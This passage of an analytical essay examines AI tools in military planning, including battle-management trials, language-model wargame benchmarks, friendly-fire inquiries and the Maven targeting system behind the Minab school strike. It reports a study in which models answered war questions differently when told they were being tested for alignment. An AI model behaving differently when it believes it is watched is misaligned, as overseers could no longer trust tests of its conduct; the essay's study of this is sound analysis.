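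Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training, allowed them an hour and put them under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, including tables of missile and jammer performance. People forgot or misremembered some of it, while the best software kept all of it. The company with the best tool had also reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. An enemy would be unlikely to leave time for that when the situation changed. Ohlund considered none of the six companies' tools ready for operational use.

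These conditions were stressful but only partly contested. The participants worked with unclassified approximations of real systems, and organisers introduced bad weather by hand, such as by closing an airfield. A later trial was somewhat more demanding. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* that the rules of engagement changed during the battle. An Air Force researcher said the tools could free operators' mental capacity, but the article gives no measurements of workload, speed or quality. None of these accounts describes a test in which the tools lost their links or received false data from an enemy.

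The May 2026 trial, MASH, linked three tools from different companies. The first identified objects, the second matched weapons to them and the third drafted plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* quotes a captain whose team went from completing one task in 50 minutes or an hour to completing five or six in the same time. That is one team's experience, and the Air Force was still analysing the data. Chains of tools also accumulate errors. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. If the first tool misidentifies a target, a polished final plan will not show the error.

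None of these trials measured how often officers caught a bad recommendation. The Air Force has published figures for how fast the tools worked and how good some of their plans were, but these don't show whether a tired officer would have noticed the cloud.

### Language models in simulated wars

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can recommend actions as well as draft plans. Researchers test them with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that every model answers. No officers take part in these tests, so the results show what sort of advice a staff might receive, but not what officers would do with it.

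*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in cities, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.85 and 0.64. All nine models also did worse when one side outnumbered the other by more than three to one. Li and colleagues call this a collapse, which seems too strong for the leading models. Three of the nine models awarded the scores, using checklists that experts in military law had helped to write. These three may have favoured answers resembling their own.

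The results for small models matter more to a unit that has lost its link, because a small model can run on a laptop in the field while a large one usually runs in a distant data centre. The three small models scored 0.16 or less in cities and took about 27 to 31 seconds per decision. Li and colleagues then compressed them by storing their numbers less precisely. Even the most compressed versions met a five-second limit in fewer than 15% of scenarios, and their advice got worse. For one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, the share of legally compliant decisions fell from 31% to 7.5%. Quality also dropped severely when the researchers removed information from the scenarios. A headquarters that plans to fall back on a small model during jamming would therefore get worse advice at a time when it was also less able to check it.

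In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions about nuclear policy, five times each. In crises, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time on every question would give five matching answers on about 44% of questions, close to the observed rate. But it would give at least four matching answers on about 84% of questions, and the models did so on only 67%. The instability must therefore be concentrated in certain questions, where the models' answers are close to evenly split.

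A staff could ask a model the same question several times and treat differing answers as a warning. It could infer much less from consistent answers, since the most consistent model in crises, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often. Repeating a question also gives the staff no new facts about the enemy.

Circumstances that an officer might consider minor also changed the advice. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and use by 8.3 percentage points, but had no significant effect on five of the eight models. Across all models, the rate was 31% when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that the gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. Their test offered fixed choices. When they allowed "None of the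 above" in a small sample, models chose it in 19% of crisis answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions. The test had no human participants for comparison, but in an earlier wargame that the researchers cite, language models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts.

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence that said they were being tested for alignment with human values cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3 and lowered every model's score. The chance of success was the strongest influence on 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties were the strongest influence on 12 with it. This shift happened mainly because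 the models gave less weight to success and domestic support, not because they generally gave more weight to civilian casualties.

The result means that a staff cannot assume a model will advise it the same way in a war as in a test, though it doesn't show that the models were deceiving anybody. Chupilkin's sentence is also much blunter than anything in a normal military exercise.

Jensen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Chupilkin's newer list included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The companies have since replaced most of these models, and by December 2026 none was its maker's strongest. The individual scores are therefore a poor guide to how a model bought by an army today would perform. Chupilkin's result may remain valid for longer, because it appeared in every model tested, across 13 developers.

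### When machine help relieves a staff and when review becomes a formality

Supporters of these tools argue that they relieve overloaded staffs. Critics reply that an officer who must approve a stream of machine recommendations will soon approve them without checking. Both can be right about the same tool, depending on how long a check takes, what information the officer has to check a recommendation against, and how often the officer sees the tool fail.

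A tool saves time only if people can check its answer faster than they could have worked it out themselves. In DASH-2, a human team took 16 minutes and the software took 8 seconds. If an officer needs one minute to check each of the ten options, the job takes just over ten minutes, which is about 1.6 times faster than the human team instead of 120 times. At two minutes per option, it is slower than the human team. Checking only the top option would save much more time, but the staff would then depend on the software's ranking. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Reading one tool's solutions at ten seconds each would take more than 16 hours.

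Some machine outputs are much easier to check than others. A navigator can quickly confirm that an aircraft has enough fuel for a proposed route, even if finding the route took a long time. Confirming that a vehicle is a launcher may require another drone flight. Machine help is most likely to relieve overload when its output is easy to check, and it can add to overload when checking is difficult.

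The aircraft experiments suggest that review need not become a formality when people can see the evidence. The cadets followed wrong advice in about one case in twelve. But they judged ten aircraft, one at a time, with no other work to do. In Cymek's X-ray study, the second checkers' effort dropped much more when they had other tasks. No comparable experiment has studied officers during a night of real staff work, so the critics' claim is plausible for busy headquarters but unproven.

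More time helps a reviewer little without independent information. Suppose the software misidentifies ten vehicles, and in eight cases the picture is misleading because the vehicle is under a net or half behind a wall. An officer who studies the same picture for an hour may correct the other two. An officer with radio intercepts or a view from a second drone has a chance of correcting all ten. A mandatory delay before approval would achieve little unless somebody used it to get another source. Having the officer record a judgement before seeing the machine's, as the cadets did, may also help, although neither aircraft experiment compared this with showing the machine's judgement first.

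Practice at handling machine failure is harder to arrange as machines improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who reviews 20 plans a day from a tool that is right 97% of the time will see about three bad plans a week. If the tool is right 99.9% of the time, the officer will see one every 50 days and may well have stopped looking for errors by then. The better tool still does less harm overall, unless an enemy finds a way to make it fail more often.

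Experience of a machine's failures can also make people trust it too little. The War Zone describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Training has to include cases in which the machine is right and the person is wrong, or it will only replace automation bias with aversion. Exercises can do this by mixing in recommendations known to be good or bad and counting how many of each the officers accept. If a staff planted 50 bad plans and its officers approved 20, their review would have stopped only 60% of the bad plans. The published DASH results don't include this measure for any tool.

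## How air defenders come to fire on friendly and civilian aircraft

Official inquiries into air defence incidents compare what the equipment recorded with what the crew believed, so they provide some evidence of how crews use what a machine shows them in real operations. In some cases the crew trusted incorrect information from the machine, but in the best-known case the data were correct and the crew misread them.

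### From a radar echo to permission to fire

Suppose a ship's radar detects an aircraft 100 km away, flying towards the ship at 900 km/h, or 15 km a minute. If the crew must fire before it comes within 40 km, they have four minutes to decide what it is.

The ship's software builds a track from several radar echoes, but position and motion alone do not show whose aircraft it is. The crew therefore uses identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded signal to which a transponder on the aircraft replies. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a British inquiry summary, describes five IFF modes that can work in parallel. Mode 1 is unencrypted and Mode 4 is encrypted. Civilian air traffic controllers also use the system.

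An encrypted reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, somebody may not have loaded the codes, or the ship's own equipment may have failed. Suppose 98 of every 100 approaching aircraft are friendly and IFF works for 95% of them. About five friendly aircraft and both hostile ones will fail to reply, so about 70% of the aircraft that don't reply are friendly.

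The crew also looks at how the aircraft is flying. A jet that descends towards a group of ships may be attacking, or it may be returning to land on the aircraft carrier. Other units may know which it is doing. A fighter can broadcast its position and identity over Link 16, the data link between allied ships and aircraft. A radar plane may have tracked it since take-off, and the carrier's crew should know which of its jets are still in the air.

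Someone then assigns the track an identity, such as friendly, hostile or unknown. This label, like the red symbol for the launcher report, does not show how doubtful the evidence was.

Permission to fire is a separate step, governed by the rules of engagement. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former U.S. fighter pilot says that a pilot who gets no friendly reply from a distant aircraft should then identify it by sight. He adds that even an aircraft with its transponder off is not a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent. The crew of a ship or missile battery cannot fly closer to identify an aircraft, so they depend more heavily on the other steps.

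### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg ran air defence for the strike group of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were firing missiles and drones at American ships. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets and narrowly missed another. The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025.

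The crews of Gettysburg and the rest of its strike group hardly knew each other. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had returned to the Red Sea three days before the incident. According to Air Force Times' account of the investigation report, one strike group official told investigators that a joint exercise longer than two days would have helped. Nobody had time to find out that something did not work and try something else.

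Its equipment was also unreliable. Link 16 had worked poorly for weeks, and the IFF system had several intermittent faults. It sometimes showed old returns, failed to display replies in Mode 5 (a newer encrypted mode), or failed to match those replies to the radar data that ships share. Several crew members told investigators that IFF often failed, but those on watch that night did not know it was failing then because nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command.

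The confusion that evening began with the planning. Gettysburg took no part in planning the group's first strikes on Yemen, and the air wing's air-defence briefing went out without full approval and did not reach every unit. The jets took off at about 5 p.m. Link 16 failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the ships. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

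The group then spent several hours fending off cruise missiles and drones (Fabey, *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*). Gettysburg had to reduce its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. The radar plane overhead also had radar trouble. As jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information. Observers on Gettysburg came to believe all the friendly aircraft had landed. When two more Super Hornets approached, the crew labelled them "unknown" instead of "friendly", and then took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

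Gettysburg fired at both between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea. The first jet was a tanker coming in to land. Its crew thought the missile was meant for a drone until it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another missile coming at them. The pilot sped away using the afterburners, and both men prepared to eject but held off. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them after its motor burned out, and they landed safely on the carrier. Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

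The strike group's staff had its first sign of trouble at 11:25, when its lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the display had shown as a cruise missile. Then somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigators, the officer running the staff's watch did not cancel an engagement or order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Others called for a cease-fire, but people ignored or did not hear them.

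"Negate" is a term from command by negation, which protects a friendly aircraft only if the superior reacts before launch. Here the two launches were at most about a minute apart. An order after two minutes would have been too late to stop the second launch, and an order after five could have protected only the third jet.

### Machine faults, crew errors and command failures

Besides the IFF trouble and the Link 16 outages, the investigators listed a fault in the Link 16 messages that carry a friendly aircraft's position and identity. That may be why the air picture stayed unclear when the link came back after 9 p.m. A Navy officer told TWZ that the problem with IFF and the Aegis combat system also affected other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

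But a fault does much less harm if the crew knows about it. When IFF has failed, every aircraft is silent, and in the example above a silent aircraft is then friendly 98% of the time instead of 71%. The people on watch still treated silence as a sign that an aircraft was hostile. Investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief" that the equipment was working.

The crew's errors included failing to follow procedures and to challenge a doubtful identification. The Navy calls the latter a lack of "forceful backup". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the finding that people on watch across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". It also reports that the investigators thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot.

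Commanders had created many of these conditions by letting the ships train together so little, leaving known faults without a proper fix and changing the jets' task at short notice. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the group.

The investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shot. The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025.

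It seems right to blame the captain for firing, but replacing him would not have repaired the IFF or given the group another month together. The finding that there was sufficient information referred to what people across the whole group had, not what was on one person's screen. The lawyer saw the friendly symbols, but the people firing did not learn of them in time. The public version of the investigation redacts many of its conclusions, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how the investigators weighed these causes. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, weak backup and lack of cohesion as contributing causes and omits the equipment. The Navy began 15 training initiatives in response to the incident.

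### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns was out of action, and a full-rudder turn at 30 knots had made the ship heel sharply. The airliner was in the air for seven minutes, and Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

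According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's Aegis system collected accurate data, but it could not identify an aircraft's type, so the crew had to do that. An operator queried the contact and received a Mode II reply with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not transmitting in Mode II. The operator had set the query to listen at the range of Bandar Abbas, a military and civilian airfield, and that setting did not automatically follow the airliner. Atmospheric conditions may have let the ship pick up another aircraft's reply. One officer suggested that the contact might be an airliner, but nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

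Then, when the airliner was between 12 and 15 nautical miles away, the crew member reporting on its track wrongly said that it was descending. Three others agreed, though perhaps not independently. The airliner was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet when Rogers fired, 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The investigators could not explain the mistake.

This finding contradicts the argument by Kahn and colleagues that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis, because Aegis had made no such identification. The crew misread correct altitude data, which is neither automation bias nor a refusal to trust the machine.

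Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the inquiry and considered none of the errors decisive. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe concluded that, given what Rogers believed, firing was the only prudent course. But Crowe was not a detached judge, since he had made errors of his own about the flight. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he had first described the airliner as diving and outside its air corridor, and the inquiry found both claims false. His argument also makes the system look worse, because if the label made no difference, any airliner that took off from Bandar Abbas during a gun battle and did not answer the radio was in much the same danger.

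Crowe wanted the large shared display to show whether a contact was climbing or descending, so that officers did not have to look back and forth between screens. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changed the tactical picture just before firing. The officer would have had only 20 or 30 seconds to do this, but reading an altitude twice takes just a few seconds.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

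During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22 March, one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. On 2 April, another hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

The battery that shot down the Tornado was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its software displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The software identified such missiles by broad criteria based on missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend. The battery's crew queried the aircraft and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

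Two identification methods failed for unrelated reasons. The Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery could not use Mode 1 instead because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The Ministry of Defence thought that this may have made the codes harder to obtain. It also thought that the battery's crew would probably have recognised the Tornado as friendly if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

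The British inquiry found that the U.S. Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, explained why that training suited a war with far more enemy missiles. In 30 days of fighting there were nine enemy ballistic missiles and 41,000 flights by allied aircraft. Suppose the software recognised every real missile but mistook one allied flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. With 900 enemy missiles and the same number of flights, less than half a percent would have been false, and a crew would have been right to trust the software and fire at once.

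The panel wanted operators to have more control over the battery and returning aircraft to have safe corridors. It wrote that exercises had already shown Mode 4's poor performance, and that it could not understand why this never led to a lasting fix. Britain's air force commander recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way. Congress ordered the U.S. Army to report each year on its corrections to Patriot, including test results, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*.

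### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Two cases from the war between the United States and Iran still lack a published inquiry. In the first, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, and all six crew members ejected safely. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the U.S. command for the Middle East, said Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. A day earlier, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port.

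By the next day, people familiar with the incident suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter rather than the ground-launched missiles that "air defences" suggests. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a journalist's account, based on three anonymous sources, that one such jet fired three missiles and hit all three aircraft. TWZ could not confirm the account. Air Data News notes that the damage to one F-15E visible in videos is consistent with a missile from behind, but neither government had confirmed which aircraft or weapon was responsible.

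If one pilot fired all three missiles, a single misidentification may have brought down the whole formation. It is not known whether the F-15Es were sending IFF replies or whether the Kuwaiti pilot queried them. Iranian pilots have claimed that they caused the confusion. The latest official data add little; *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, September 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service counted all three jets as friendly-fire losses.

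On 4 December 2026, after Iran launched drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces, an American F-16 went down off the coast of Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and was rescued in good condition. Two days later, CENTCOM gave the preliminary cause as "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) also reports confirmed friendly fire, based on the preliminary investigation. It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly.

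CENTCOM has not blamed software or automation for either incident. A modern fighter helps its pilot find and identify targets, but that is not evidence that its equipment failed or that the pilot trusted it too much.

### What the cases have in common and where they differ

The three cases with detailed inquiries can be compared step by step.

| Step | Vincennes | Tornado | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|
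| Electronic query | Reply probably came from another aircraft | No reply; fault on the aircraft, codes missing at the battery | Faults in the ship's own equipment |
| Flight behaviour | Climbing, but reported as descending | Descent matched the software's missile profile | Approaching the carrier to land |
| Other units | No answer to radio warnings | Contact only through a neighbouring battery | Friendly symbols seen, but no prompt order to stop |
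| Identity assigned | F-14 fighter | Anti-radiation missile | Unknown, then cruise missile |
| Time to decide | Less than 5 minutes | About 1 minute | Enough, according to investigators |

Identification by IFF went wrong in all three cases, but at a different point each time. A better transponder would probably have saved the Tornado but might not have helped the jets near Gettysburg. In each case the crew expected an attack, and the aircraft was heading towards them for an innocent reason. None of the crews had proof that the aircraft was hostile or that it was friendly, only signs that fitted an attack.

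The Patriot software misclassified the Tornado, but the altitude data on Vincennes were correct. On Gettysburg, the equipment failed to provide evidence that would have identified the jets as friendly. Telling crews to trust their machines more might have saved the airliner, but such trust contributed to the loss of the Tornado. Crews need to know which readings are reliable at that moment, and the Gettysburg crew did not.

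Shortage of time also only partly explains these mistakes. It mattered a great deal for the Patriot crew and for Rogers, but the Gettysburg investigators thought there had been time to prevent the mistake. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Navy officials repeatedly called all four incidents on that deployment preventable despite the pressure of combat. In Gettysburg's case, the haste came earlier, when the group skipped joint training and changed its plans in the middle of the operation.

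The verdicts on the two captains differ partly because the reviewers applied different standards. Crowe judged Rogers by what Rogers believed at the time, while the Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges by everything he could have known. Rogers might have fared worse under the investigators' standard, since his ship had the aircraft's correct altitude, and Hodges might have fared better under Crowe's.

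First reports of such incidents are often wrong. Crowe's errors about the airliner are one example. Another is the Tornado, which early accounts described as straying from its safe return route. The inquiry found that it had followed the published speeds and heights. CENTCOM's first statement about Gettysburg mentioned the jet that was lost but not the second jet, which the missile narrowly missed. Any explanation of the F-16's loss given only two days afterward should therefore be treated as provisional.

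### Engagements that went right

Inquiries begin after a crew has hit the wrong aircraft and seldom cover crews who identified a contact correctly, so they show how identification fails but not how often.

The Patriot figures come closest to an error rate. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements of ballistic missiles as successes and the other as a probable success. Patriot batteries also shot down two allied aircraft, so two of their 11 targets (18%) were friendly. Allied aircraft made 41,000 flights, so about one flight in 20,000 was lost this way. The first figure indicates how far to trust a decision to fire, and the second indicates how dangerous it was to fly near the batteries. Neither figure includes aircraft that a battery locked on to without firing, of which there was at least one, an American F-16. An American aircraft also attacked a Patriot battery that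 its pilot mistook for an enemy one.

Less data is available for the Red Sea. On the night of the Gettysburg incident, the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, a U.S. official told TWZ in *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Counting the two Super Hornets, the group fired at six known targets, two of them friendly, and may have fired at others and missed. The record looks much better over the longer campaign. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and more than 30 American warships took part in the fighting. But the Navy has not published how many friendly flights those ships tracked or how often a crew nearly fired on one.

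Decisions not to shoot leave even fewer records. The day before Vincennes fired, another American ship, USS Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14 and nobody was hurt. Holding fire can also be a fatal mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. In response, the Navy made clear to its captains in the Gulf that they did not have to be shot at before firing. Rogers was operating under those revised rules when he fired on the airliner 14 months after the attack on Stark.

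## How target lists outgrow the capacity to check them

The crews in those incidents had minutes to judge one approaching aircraft. Air campaign planners may have months to judge a building, but they have thousands of buildings on their list. When the list grows faster than the staff, each entry gets less attention, and a wrong entry can lead to a missile strike without anyone rechecking the site.

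### From an intelligence record to a strike

The rocket launcher beside the wood was a fleeting target that a drone crew happened to see. Planners choose deliberate targets, such as naval bases, in advance. In the United States, a deliberate target begins as a record in a database that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains. Each record has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and military agencies and commands must keep the intelligence behind it current, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. CENTCOM keeps its own target list, built up over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*).

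Before a strike, staff may vet the target by checking that the intelligence behind it is accurate. American doctrine makes this step optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting. Planners also estimate how many civilians the strike would kill, and lawyers judge whether it would be lawful. The regional commander may then approve the strike, or the decision may go up to the defense secretary and the president. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet, gives this fairly conventional description. Former officers told Albergotti that people review the targets once more in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

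| Check | What it should catch | How a wrong record can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of the record | A site whose use has changed | Nobody enters the change |
| Vetting | Old or weak intelligence | Staff skip it, or reread the same old sources |
| No-strike list | Schools, hospitals and other protected sites | The site is missing because the record calls it military |
| Casualty estimate | Civilians in or near the building | Planners assume that only soldiers work there |
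| Legal review | An unlawful target or excessive harm | Lawyers judge the building as the record describes it |
| Last review | Recent changes | The change happened years ago and looks normal |
| Commander's approval | A strike not worth its risks | The commander sees a target that has passed every check |

Multiple checks catch far fewer errors if they all rely on the same record. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are civilian buildings, and that each of three checks catches 70% of such errors. If the three teams use independent sources, there is about a one in four chance that at least one civilian building gets through. If the second and third teams only reread what the first team read, about three get through.

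### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System puts much of this work on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, when drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how an operator uses Maven to select and strike a target. The software collects data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals, and at CENTCOM it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. Once the operator picks a target, the software ranks the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The operator can order the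 strike from the same screen and watch the result. Staff used to transfer this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

Maven later gained language models that could search and summarise documents, find patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. During the Iran war the model was Anthropic's Claude, which Defense One describes as one part of Maven rather than a separate targeting system.

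In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell performed as well as a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but gives no error rate for either cell. The smaller cell also has far fewer people who might notice a mistake. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather. The software has improved since, so these figures are a poor guide to its accuracy in 2026.

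Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 afterwards. Manson also warned that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding.

### The arithmetic of review

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. According to CSIS, that was ten times as many as was possible before. The review times and staff numbers below are invented for illustration.

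If each of 1,000 targets needs one hour of review, the work takes 1,000 hours. Finishing it in 24 hours requires about 42 reviewers on duty at all times, or about 126 people in eight-hour shifts. With only ten reviewers on duty at all times, there would be 240 hours for review, or 14.4 minutes per target.

| Targets in 24 hours | Reviewers on duty, at one hour each | Minutes per target with ten reviewers |
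|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 4 | 144 |
| 1,000 | About 42 | 14.4 |
| 5,000 | About 208 | 2.9 |

Fourteen minutes may be plenty to check an airfield that appeared in last week's satellite pictures, but it's very little for a building that nobody has examined in years, since the reviewer may need to order new images, search local websites and ask another agency. A sensible staff would therefore spend more time on targets with old records. If ten reviewers spend five minutes on each of the 900 targets with recent records, they have 99 minutes left for each of the other 100. This works only if most records are recent and somebody knows which ones are old.

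The same ten people could also start earlier. Working eight hours a day, they could give all 1,000 targets an hour each in 12.5 working days before the war. A country that picks the date of its first strike has that option, so the size of the opening salvo doesn't by itself excuse a thin review. Reviewing targets early gets harder once the fighting begins. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that 13,000 targets had been struck by the one-month mark. That is an average of more than 400 a day after the first day, and planners cannot have known all of them in advance.

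A shortage of reviewers is also easy to miss. In the overload model, wrong orders return to headquarters as new work, but a missile that hits the wrong building may produce no query for days. A staff that shortens its reviews can therefore clear its queue and appear to be coping.

### The school in Minab

Satellite images of Minab, a town in southern Iran, show that in 2013 the building that became the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School was inside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Images from 2016 show a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). A playground and sports markings also appeared years before the war (Chennamkulath, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, 2026). The school had a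 website, which Reuters examined in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* (The Business Standard).

The US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target, a classification that Just Security traces to the time when the building belonged to the base. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder, that tool had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

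The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used for targeting were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, roughly three years after the fence first appeared in satellite pictures, so newer images might not have helped unless someone had compared them with older ones or looked up what the building was.

Three sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly warned that outdated intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", as quoted in Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). Two of them said senior commanders bypassed the warnings out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists for the start of the war. Analysts could not update everything in time. The sources are anonymous, and it is unclear how many other targets carried the same warning. If hundreds did, commanders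 may have stopped treating it as a reason to pause.

American and Israeli strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time on 28 February. The provincial governor said the school in Minab was hit at 10.45, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). It was a Saturday, the start of the Iranian working week, and Just Security puts the number of pupils present at 170 to 264. Four of five munitions experts consulted by Reuters thought the weapon was probably a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school itself.

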